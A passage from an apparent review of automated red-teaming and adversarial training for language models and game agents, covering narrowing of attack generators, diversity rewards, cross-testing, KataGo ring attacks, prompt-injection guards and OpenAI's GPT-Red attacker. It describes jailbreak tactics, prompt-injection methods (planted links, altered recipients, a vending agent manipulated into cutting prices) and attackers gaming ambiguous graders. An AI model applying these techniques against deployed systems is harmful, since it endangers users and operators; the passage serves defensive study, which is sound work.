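The shift towards fiction matches what Bullwinkel and colleagues saw, with a different target and no instruction about strategy. But the most common tactic had about the same share before and after training, so by this measure, training mostly changed which tactic was most common. The share before training is a rough estimate because it is based on only 20 successful attacks.

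The runs also differed more than their ADRs suggest. Runs 1 and 3 lost almost the same amount of spread, but run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in fiction, while run 3's successes were divided among four tactics, none above 32%. ADR can therefore fall because a generator uses fewer tactics or because it words each tactic more uniformly. These two changes would probably leave a target with different gaps.

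The study has other limits. Tava worked alone, reused the same 26 goals for every check, and never used the 380 goals set aside for final tests. Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, but decided to do so after the latest measurements had put all three runs clearly below 0.75. Stopping then tends to exaggerate an effect, particularly one that has reversed before. Because no run used a frozen target, the results also don't show whether co-training contributed to the narrowing or reinforcement learning alone would have caused it.

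Tava found that the hardened target refused at most two extra harmless requests out of 56, but didn't test it against other attacks. The experiment is good evidence that the generator narrowed, but it doesn't show whether this made the target less robust, which is the biggest gap for anyone deciding how long to run a loop.

### Rewards for being different

The most direct remedy is to reward variety. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. A language model first wrote thousands of attack goals, each with its own test of success. The generator then made several attacks in a row for each goal. Its reward for an attack was the product of several scores, including one for success and one for its difference from the most similar earlier attempt.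 To stop the generator from raising the difference score by changing the subject, the researchers removed the part of the embedding that represents the goal and compared the rest, which they treat as style.

| Generator | Success (%) | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success | 96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also rewarded for novelty ("curiosity") | 69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
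| Given varied goals and examples | 89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for a new style | 79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Rewarding only success nearly eliminated variety in the attacks. The full method restored much of the variety in style but lowered the success rate by 17 points, although results differed considerably between training runs.

A generator can raise its variety score without finding new weaknesses. Beutel and colleagues had to penalize long attacks because adding arbitrary text was an easy way to make them seem different. Attacks from the curiosity method looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher score. Most attacks from the multi-step generators also missed their assigned goals. About 80% or more set off a general moderation filter, but only 3% passed the test for the specific goal. *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds that rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first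 but lose their effect as optimization continues.

Beutel and colleagues didn't retrain a target on the more varied attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added variety was worth the lower success rate. Another option is to train one generator against many different defenders, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest and *GPT-Red* does.

### An archive with a place for every kind of attack

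*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) enforces variety with a grid. In its safety experiments, the grid crosses ten kinds of harm with ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspellings, and each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far. At each step, a language model rewrites an attack from one cell to fit another. A judge model compares the target's answers to the new attack and to the one already in that cell, and the cell keeps whichever attack drew the more harmful answer. *RainbowPlus* (2025) extends the idea by keeping many attacks per cell.

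A full grid can still contain nearly the same attack 100 times, because one attack may fit several categories. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard rewrites that are too close to the original. Removing this filter raised the attack success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the word overlap within the archive from 0.42 to 0.79.

They also built 15 archives of attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, a small Meta chatbot, trained it to refuse the attacks in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The success rate on those three fell from 92% to 0.3%, but attacks from a new search against the retrained model succeeded 39% of the time. The three test archives came from a search against the old version of the model, so testing on them overstated the retrained model's robustness, as testing on recorded PAIR attacks did for CHASE's target.

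The second search still did much worse than the first, so the grid was far from exhausted after one round. The researchers expected more rounds to help but didn't run them.

### Testing one generator's defense against another's attacks

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, offer the most direct evidence that a generator's variety affects the target. Their method builds on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

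π(y) = R(y) / Z

Here y is an attack, R(y) is the harmfulness score of the target's answer to y, and Z is the sum of the scores of all possible attacks. In the invented example with two framings, such a generator would settle at 60% novels and 40% translations.

Nobody can add up the scores of all possible texts, so earlier versions estimated Z during training, and a poor estimate could make the generator collapse onto a few attacks. Kwon and colleagues compare attacks in pairs instead, and minimize

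[log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]²

Z cancels out of both ratios. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal scores, where the difference may be noise. It gives no reward for gibberish, which safety classifiers sometimes rate as mildly harmful.

Each generator wrote 1,024 attacks on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers grouped similar successful attacks and counted the groups. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 92% of the time but produced only three groups. The older GFlowNet method succeeded 94% of the time and produced 18 groups, while Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 93% of the time and produced 134.

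Next, they trained a separate copy of the target to refuse each method's attacks, and tested every copy against every method. The table shows some of the resulting attack success rates, in percent.

| Attacks from | No defense | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.8 | 4.7 | 64.1 | 0.03 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
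| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6 | 22.5 | 83.2 | 0.8 |

Every target resisted the kind of attack it had trained on. Rainbow Teaming succeeded against the Rainbow-trained target 1.8% of the time, while another generator succeeded 83% of the time. A developer who tested that target only with Rainbow Teaming might have stopped after seeing the 1.8% rate.

The comparison between the two GFlowNet methods isolates variety best, because their success rates against the untrained target were almost equal. Training on the more varied attacks stopped nearly all of the less varied ones, while training on the less varied attacks left the more varied ones with a 22.5% success rate. The number of groups doesn't fully explain the protection, because Rainbow Teaming's attacks formed 33 groups, compared with 18 for the older GFlowNet's, but gave much less protection against Stable-GFlowNet. The two GFlowNet methods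 are closely related and probably produce similar attacks, so the training attacks' resemblance to the test attacks may have mattered as much as their variety.

Jailbreak-R1, a larger generator that other researchers had trained, provides a more independent check. Training the target on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks cut Jailbreak-R1's success rate from 7.4% to 0.6%, though Jailbreak-R1 was a weak attacker to begin with. These figures don't account for over-refusal. The experiment also used very small models and only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether a generator with more varied attacks keeps its advantage over more rounds.

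### Model collapse

Narrowing resembles the better-known problem of model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which cites 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues, uses the term for the gradual decline of a generative model trained repeatedly on its own outputs. Each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous one's output, so rare kinds of text can drop out by chance. If one text in 1,000 is of a rare kind, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on a sample with none has no examples of that kind to learn from, and neither do its successors.

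Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the decline depends on throwing old data away. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories, with each model writing new stories for the next. Test error rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the existing collection.

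They explain the difference with a simpler, linear model. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, generation i adds 1/i² as much error as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. This limit depends on keeping the original data. With an equally large but fully synthetic dataset, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

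Even with accumulation, variety declined in an experiment with pictures of faces, and the model stopped generating details such as glasses. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, claims that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome, though part of its argument reuses a derivation from a different setting. Another proposed remedy is to discard generated data that fails verification, which removes errors but can't bring back a kind of text that the model no longer writes.

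This account only partly fits a generator in a training loop. The closest match is MART, in which Ge and colleagues trained the generator on its own successful prompts. A rare kind of attack could vanish from that data by chance. Keeping the older prompts, especially the human-written ones, should make that less likely.

The GRPO generators learned from scores instead of copying earlier outputs, so every update brought in outside information about which attacks still worked on the target. If the target learns to refuse requests disguised as crime novels, the generator's reward for writing them falls. A model trained only on its own text gets no such correction. The cause of the narrowing also differs, because rewards can narrow the attacks without any sampling error. In the invented example, novels reached 98% because they worked more often, and more real data in the generator's training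 set wouldn't change that unless the reward changed too.

Verifying attacks by keeping only those that succeed can even speed up the narrowing, because most of the attacks kept will be of the kind that already works best.

Keeping old attacks in the target's training data still guards against forgetting, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues' guarantee applies to error on data like the original collection, not to error on new kinds of attack.

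## Tests by attackers from outside the loop

Kwon and colleagues found the weakness in their Rainbow-trained target by attacking it with other generators. More rounds of Rainbow Teaming might never have exposed that weakness.

### Blind spots that generator and target share

Suppose people start writing a slur as a number code that a loop's generator never produces. One hate speech filter might miss every post that uses the code and another might catch them all, yet both could have the same attack success rate in every round. Analyzing the loop's own data cannot reveal this difference, because none of its examples contain the code. Someone who knows the code could find it by testing both filters on a single post.

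*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason to expect shared gaps. If a language model could identify the texts that the best available classifier got wrong, developers could use it to build a better classifier. They therefore can't count on an attacking model to judge texts more accurately than the classifier does. A search such as GCG can still find possible errors by trial and error, but somebody has to confirm them. That was easy for Howe and colleagues' inserted tokens, but a freely written text needs a more accurate judge than the target classifier.

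The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to do without such a judge. They trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing texts on which the two disagreed. Often one classifier had wrongly flagged an acceptable text, so the loop had not found a dangerous text that a classifier had missed. The texts also lacked variety, and the method can't reward a text that both classifiers misjudge.

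A former member of the team has described a related problem with automatic searches for realistic attacks. With a small language model and a badly tuned threshold, the searches often ended in strings of seemingly random words that the language model rated as fairly likely and the classifier rated as harmless, though any reader would have rejected them. Neither these searches nor upgraded versions seemed to improve adversarial training much.

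### The cross-test table

A cross-test table compares defenses against different sources of attacks. Each row is a defense, labeled by what it trained on, and each column is a source of attacks. The invented example below gives the percentage of attacks that get past each hate speech filter. Each filter faces the same number of attempts from every source.

| Filter trained on | Generator A | Generator B | People |
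|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts only | 40 | 38 | 42 |
| A's attacks, 2 rounds | 12 | 27 | 30 |
| A's attacks, 4 rounds | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| B's attacks, 2 rounds | 25 | 14 | 27 |
| B's attacks, 4 rounds | 25 | 13 | 27 |
| Both, 4 rounds | 4 | 13 | 25 |

Two rounds of training against generator A make the filter more robust to every attacker. Two more rounds cut A's success rate from 12% to 3% but change nothing in the other columns, which is a divergence. The filter trained against B plateaus, with results that barely change in any column after round two. Because B's own success rate also levels off, a developer training against B would see that the loop had stalled, while one training against A would see steady progress.

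The last row suggests that people find attacks that both generators miss. Training on both generators brings their success rates down to 13% or less, but people still succeed 25% of the time. Testing with only the generators would make this filter look much safer than it is.

The top row shows whether the attackers are strong enough for the test to be informative. If generator A had succeeded only 5% of the time against the unhardened filter, its 3% success rate against the hardened one would be little evidence that the training helped. Attackers also need an equal chance to adapt to each filter. *GPT-Red* reports that attackers trained against a single defender did worse against others, so an attacker tuned to one filter can make the rest look robust.

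*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which introduced the co-training method AdvGame, has a real table of this kind comparing AdvGame with Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam on harmful requests from HarmBench. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for a Qwen model.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
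| After Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| After AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

AdvGame's target resisted PAIR and TAP about as well as it resisted its own generator, so there is no sign that its robustness is limited to that generator when attacks are written in readable language, the kind the method mainly addresses. GCG's token strings still worked a quarter of the time. A Llama model gave similar results, with success rates of 24.4% for GCG and 9–13% for the other three attacks. The ranking of methods also depends on the attack. PAIR succeeded about a fifth as often against AdvGame as against Self-RedTeam, while GCG succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame. The table covers only finished models, so it doesn't show when the gains stopped during training.

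### Fixed collections and adaptive attacks

A column can hold a fixed collection of attacks or a live attacker. Fixed collections take few resources to run and give every target the same test, which makes small differences easier to measure. They also detect forgetting well, because a target that starts to fail on old attacks has clearly got worse.

Developers learn much less when a filter passes a fixed test than when it fails one. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of 1,000 recorded posts. An attacker whose post is blocked can rewrite it, and if each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten will get through about 40% of the time. The test doesn't measure this because the recorded posts never change. Many of them may also have been collected because they fooled an older model, and developers have had the most time to fix the weaknesses those posts exploited.

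"Adaptive" has two common meanings, which *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, separates. In machine learning, the word usually describes attackers who know how the defense works ("defense-adaptive" in the paper's terms). In computer security, it usually describes attackers who refine an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target ("iterative-adaptive"). PAIR uses no knowledge of the target's training, so it is only iterative-adaptive. A developer who reports that a target survived "adaptive attacks" should say which kind.

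Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than recorded ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Defenses sometimes do better in live tests. In Markasserithodi and colleagues' experiment, the mean score of the five outside attacks kept falling for three rounds, though a failed attack shows only that one attacker found no weakness within its budget.

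### Redwood Research's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues wanted a classifier that would almost never fail, and they chose a simple task to try it on. A language model added one sentence to each three-sentence excerpt of fan fiction, and the classifier had to block any addition that introduced an injury. Injury here meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

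The classifier went through three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, contractors wrote texts that described injuries but that the classifier still accepted. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those texts. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Each round's examples replaced an equal number of ordinary ones, so all four versions of the classifier, including the original, trained on the same amount of data.

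In the main test, contractors used the tool to attack the finished classifiers. Each day the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without saying which one it was. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. The table gives the average number of minutes per successful attack, with 95% intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
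| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure. At these rates, a contractor using the tool for eight hours would find about 18 failures instead of 37, still far from the reliability the team wanted. The test was adaptive, since contractors saw the score change as they edited. But it was only partly external, because the training data came from the same kind of contractor using the same tool.

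The researchers also tested each classifier on the attacks aimed at the others. The final classifier resisted most attacks aimed at earlier versions. The attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on those versions, so most of its remaining failures were old ones that training hadn't fixed, and there was little sign of forgetting.

On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious continuations. This low miss rate came largely from a strict threshold, which blocked any text that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. As a result, the final classifier also rejected 24.5% of harmless continuations. That did little harm here, because the language model could write another one and readers rated the results about as highly, but a hate speech filter that removed a quarter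 of harmless posts would be unusable.

Most of the contractors' successful attacks on the hardened classifiers only implied an injury. But a member of the research team, using the same tool for about an hour, got the final classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the researchers searching for attacks differently from the contractors. Human attackers can therefore share blind spots too, so test results depend on who the attackers are.

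The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive. It suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the team's own attacks. Contractors had found simple tactics and repeated them, and the researchers had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool. The 304-million-parameter classifier had also learned little from those examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted texts set aside for validation. The project is therefore weak evidence about what more rounds could do for a larger model. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check, where it could retrain much more often.

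### Go programs after nine rounds

The board game Go allows many more rounds because the rules determine the winner, so nobody has to label anything. A Go program chooses moves instead of categories, but it also has to judge which groups of stones are safe, and attackers can exploit its mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe, then captures the ring. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateur players can beat the attacking program.

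KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. Newer versions soon beat the original adversary, but each time researchers could train a new one to beat them. The table shows the results of these ring attacks. The search column gives KataGo's visits per move, a measure of how many continuations it explores before playing.

| Version of KataGo | Search | Games won by an updated adversary |
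|---|---|---|
| 2022, before adversarial training | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the measured changes between versions are only approximate. But if the tests had kept using the 2022 adversary, the problem would have seemed solved by 2023.

The last two results come from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), who also ran a full training loop of nine rounds. In each round, the target played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results against that adversary stopped improving. They then trained the adversary against a frozen copy of the new target.

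Training worked by the loop's own measure. With 256 visits, each target quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time. The researchers also tested every adversary against every target. Targets generally beat all earlier adversaries, and adversaries beat all earlier targets, so the two weren't just cycling through the same strategies.

Further training of the loop's adversary against the final target produced one that won 90% of its games, and still won 42% when the target had 65,536 visits. Training this adversary took 26% as much compute as training the target. A separate adversary started from an early version of the original attack, before it had learned to exploit rings, and never trained against the loop's intermediate targets. It rediscovered the ring attack and won 81% of games against the target with 512 visits, which is enough for superhuman play. Its training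 took less than 5% as much compute as the target's.

The separate adversary did much worse when the target searched more deeply. It won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and it had stopped improving with training. The original adversary had won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo with that much search. Nine rounds therefore made the target considerably harder to attack with little compute, but did not make it robust.

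Fresh adversaries also help show whether attacks are failing because the target is robust or because the generator has run out of new ones. The loops with language models left this question open. In rounds five, six and eight, the loop's adversary did poorly against the newly trained target, and a developer might reasonably have stopped there. But the final adversary beat those targets too, even when the targets searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck and that the targets had been no more robust than the last one.

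All the loop's adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the target had to learn them almost one at a time. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, which limited how many variations the loop could cover. Tseng and colleagues suggest ways to generate more varied attacks with less compute.

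They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and a ring adversary still beat it in 78% of games. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only an equally strong copy of itself gains little from exploring positions that both misjudge. This explanation fits the argument about shared gaps, but they didn't test it directly. There appears to be no published retest of more recent Go programs, so these win rates only cover programs as of 2024.

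### A guard that recognises unfamiliar attacks

Training can also transfer well to attacks from other sources. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) trained AgentRedGuard, a small classifier that looks for prompt injections in what an AI agent reads from services such as Gmail and Salesforce. They trained it on 660 attacks, written by two Claude models, and 3,070 harmless texts.

The attacks were of three types: those that get the agent to pass on a malicious link, those that change a message's recipient, and those that change its contents. Dingeto and Leeney trained three more versions of the guard, each without one of the types, and measured recall, the share of attacks caught, on the missing type. Recall was 87.0% for links, 81.7% for recipients and 88.6% for contents. The full guard also caught 88.2% of attacks in which text planted in one service led the agent to act in another,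 although it had trained only on attacks within one service.

They also tested attacks by models that had supplied no training data.

| Attacks written by | Attacks caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The two Claude models | 99.2% | 97.7–100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% | 81.4–89.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 83.3–95.6 |

The Claude attacks in this test came through four services left out of the training data. Detection drops by a modest nine to 14 points for unfamiliar attackers, so the guard seems to have learned much more than one generator's style. It also raised no false alarms on 110 realistic harmless texts, so it didn't get these results by flagging everything. The drop still raises the share of missed attacks from under 1% to between 10% and 15%.

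The attackers came from different developers but were also less independent than that suggests. Dingeto and Leeney gave them all the same definitions of the attack types, and the GPT and Gemini models attacked scenarios from the same collection that supplied the training data. Each scenario defined success by a specific phrase, link or address, so different models probably planted some of the same ones. The researchers attribute the guard's performance to surface features that the attacks share, such as fake audit notes and official-sounding web domains. Those features make transfer easier within this benchmark, but a person who knew about them could leave them out.

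None of these tests used an attacker who was trying to get past the guard. When Dingeto and Leeney added the guard to three working agents, attack success fell from 86–88% to 10–11%, but they replayed attacks that had already beaten the same agents without a guard. In a separate test without the guard, allowing repeated attempts raised attack success by 13.6 points over a single fixed attack. Letting the attacker learn from its failures added another 8.3 points, though that gain is uncertain (interval −4 to 21). The guard's weights are public, so an attacker could run it privately and rewrite a message until it passed.

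## Results from deployed systems

AI companies use the same kind of training on the models they sell, with far more computing power than most researchers have. Many of their published results concern prompt injection, since an agent that reads email or web pages will eventually read something an attacker wrote.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested and hardened its Gemini models. The team tested defenses against non-adaptive attacks and then adaptive ones. They also fine-tuned Gemini on adversarial examples, ran adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5, and combined the training with other defenses.

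OpenAI describes a similar cycle for Atlas, its AI browser. When OpenAI's automated attacks found a new class of prompt injections, the company released an update with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. Changing both at once makes sense for users, but readers can't tell from this update how much the training contributed.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the strongest published case that such a loop keeps paying off.

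### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red is a generator that started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then trained it with roughly as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on a model it releases. Each training attempt follows these steps:

1. The program picks a task, such as answering a question from a user's files, and one of several target models to do it.
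2. It picks something the target will read along the way, such as an email or a web page, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as leaking private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target, and revises it until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automatic checks reject the final attack, and GPT-Red earns nothing, if it breaks the rules on what a real attacker could change.
5. The target carries on with its task with the attack in place.
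6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target does the harmful thing. The target earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Rewarding the target for finishing its task discourages it from refusing everything. In a test with an untrained attacker, *GPT-Red* found that revising one attack step by step worked better than making the same number of separate attempts.

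Labels are easier to check here than in hate speech, because a program can often verify whether the target leaked a secret or broke a rule. But the attackers in OpenAI's experiments learned to exploit ambiguous rules by writing requests for which the grader marked a reasonable answer as a violation. A target that trains on such requests learns the grader's quirks, which is the same wrong-label problem. OpenAI later changed the grading to remove some of the ambiguity.

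### Frozen attackers, trained attackers and several targets

Training the attacker takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI ran smaller experiments to see what that training adds. They used the *IH-Challenge* tasks, in which a message tries to make a model break higher-priority instructions. OpenAI trained a small GPT-5 model against each of three kinds of attacker: frozen language models, frozen models that could try out and revise their attacks, and an attacker that trained alongside the target. The target that faced the trained attacker improved fastest, with its score on held-out tests rising almost without interruption, and ended up the most robust.

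The held-out tests probably favor targets trained against a trained attacker. Five of the six benchmarks that OpenAI describes for this kind of attack consist largely of attacks from its own automated attackers, most of them trained in other runs. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from outside the company. Training against a trained attacker exposes the target to more attacks of that kind, so the comparison shows less about attacks by people.

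During self-play, the attack success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. OpenAI also tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the target. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly every saved target, which is evidence against cycling.

Attackers trained against a frozen target were more likely to settle on a few strategies, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. However, OpenAI's preliminary self-play runs with a single learning target often ended in narrow attacks too, and the attacks from Tava's generators also became less varied against a changing target. Updating the target therefore isn't enough to keep attacks varied.

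To fix this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many targets that were robust to different attacks. A strategy that beats one target may fail against the next, so the attacker has to find each target's weaknesses. In a demonstration with nine frozen targets, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the other eight.

This shows that the attacker adapted to its opponents, which is a plausible way to slow the narrowing. But the paper doesn't count the strategies or measure how different the attacks were. It also doesn't compare models hardened by an attacker with one opponent to those hardened by an attacker with many, so the benefit to the target is only inferred.

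### What GPT-5.6's scores measure

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play against older models, up to GPT-5.5, and then used the finished attacker to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. GPT-5.6 was not part of the self-play, so its adversarial training was closer to one round with a very strong generator than to a loop.

The repeated rounds took place across successive model releases. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the *GPT-Red* paper and with GPT-5.3 according to the *GPT-Red* announcement. The releases also differ in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so the improvement from release to release can't all be attributed to the loop.

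OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against attacks hidden in outside content in several ways:

- It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they beat a target model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each type of task, and every task that involved working as a coding agent. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in all of these tests and 89% in the best one.
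- GPT-Red attacked the finished model directly, in scenarios from a public competition in late 2025. Less than 4% of its attempts succeeded, and the rate had fallen with every release since GPT-5.3.
- OpenAI replayed attacks that people had written for that competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, apart from one apparent failure that turned out to be a grading mistake.

Scores were lowest on the held-out attacks and tasks. In the worst case, nearly half of the attacks may still have worked, although OpenAI notes that ambiguous tasks and grading errors keep some scores below 100%. The tests still show that GPT-5.6 learned more than the particular attacks in its training data, because it coped with stronger attacks than it had trained on and with a type of task left out of that training.

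The results on held-out tasks are OpenAI's best evidence that GPT-5.6 didn't merely memorise its training attacks. They don't show how well the model resists other attackers, because GPT-Red wrote both the training and test attacks. In terms of the coverage formula, holding out tasks gives a stricter test of e_in but reveals little about e_out. The paper says that "robustness remains far from solved".

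The live attacks in the competition scenarios have a similar limit. GPT-Red could try an attack on GPT-5.6 and revise it, but the newest model it had trained against was GPT-5.5. A stricter test, like the one in the Go experiment, would continue GPT-Red's training against GPT-5.6, or train a new attacker from scratch, and measure how quickly the success rate recovered.

One of OpenAI's results suggests that GPT-Red misses some weaknesses. In tests where the attack comes directly from the user, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts. On a recorded set of attacks from an earlier attacker that specialised in a single technique, GPT-5.6 failed 4.1% of the time, compared with 94.8% for GPT-5.1. The 4.1% rate is about 80 times the failure rate against GPT-Red, but this ratio is only a rough indication because the sets contain different tasks and OpenAI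 chose the recorded attacks for their strength.

### The perfect score against people

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition that supplied the human attacks. Participants had to get an agent to do something harmful while leaving no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The competition covered agents that call other software, write code or operate a computer, and OpenAI's replay used attacks on the first type.

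GPT-5.6 got its perfect score on a fairly easy test. In OpenAI's replica of the competition, people beat GPT-5.1 in only 13% of the scenarios, while GPT-Red beat it in 84%. A model no better than GPT-5.1 would therefore have resisted the human attacks in 87% of them. The test also replayed attacks that people had written against earlier models, so nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red's 84% shows that a trained attacker can work outside its training tasks. In another test, it had to manipulate a vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the real system, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. This is better evidence about GPT-Red's ability to attack than about GPT-5.6's ability to resist attacks.

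### The next release and an outside benchmark

Recorded attacks quickly lose their value as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on two older collections of such attacks. One contains attacks made through connectors, which link models to services such as email, and the other contains stronger attacks made through web search and other software. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model resisted.

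| Model | Connectors | Search and other software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 91.0 |

From GPT-5.4 onwards, scores on the connector attacks had almost no room to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT again scored 100%. OpenAI dropped both collections for its next model because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

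That model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026 and continues the training with automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates how well AI systems resist attack. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public arena to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The table compares this estimate with OpenAI's tests, which give the average success rate of a single attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures against GPT-Red come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

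| Attacks | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, directly from the user | One attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, hidden in outside content | One attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, hidden in outside content | Any of 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to resist nearly all human attacks in OpenAI's replay, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded in more than a quarter of cases when allowed 15 attempts. The results are compatible because Gray Swan chose newer attacks and covered coding and computer use, and repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds.

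Astra improved on every measure, including against attacks from outside OpenAI, but it improved much more against OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red. The success rate of GPT-Red's hidden attacks fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level, while that of Gray Swan's attacks fell to about a third.

The measures differ, so this comparison uses a rough conversion. If every GPT-Red attempt had the same independent chance of success, 15 attempts would have broken GPT-5.6 Sol 44% of the time and would break Astra 3% of the time. On that assumption, GPT-Red did better than Gray Swan's attacks against the older model and worse against the newer one. A training loop would produce this pattern if it was quicker to fix the weaknesses its generator could find than to fix others.

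The conversion exaggerates GPT-Red's success over 15 attempts, because some scenarios are easier than others and repeated failures in a hard scenario aren't independent. Correcting for this could shrink the contrast or even remove the older model's apparent greater weakness to GPT-Red. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, so part of the improvement on its benchmark may have come from the safeguards rather than from training. Still, an outside benchmark of this size is better evidence than anything OpenAI had published for GPT-5.6, and it shows a real improvement and a substantial remaining failure rate.

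Gray Swan's attacks date from the first months of 2026, before either model's release. They test how well robustness carries over to attacks from another source, but not how well it holds up against attacks people could devise after studying Astra.

### Jailbreaks and the limits of injection training

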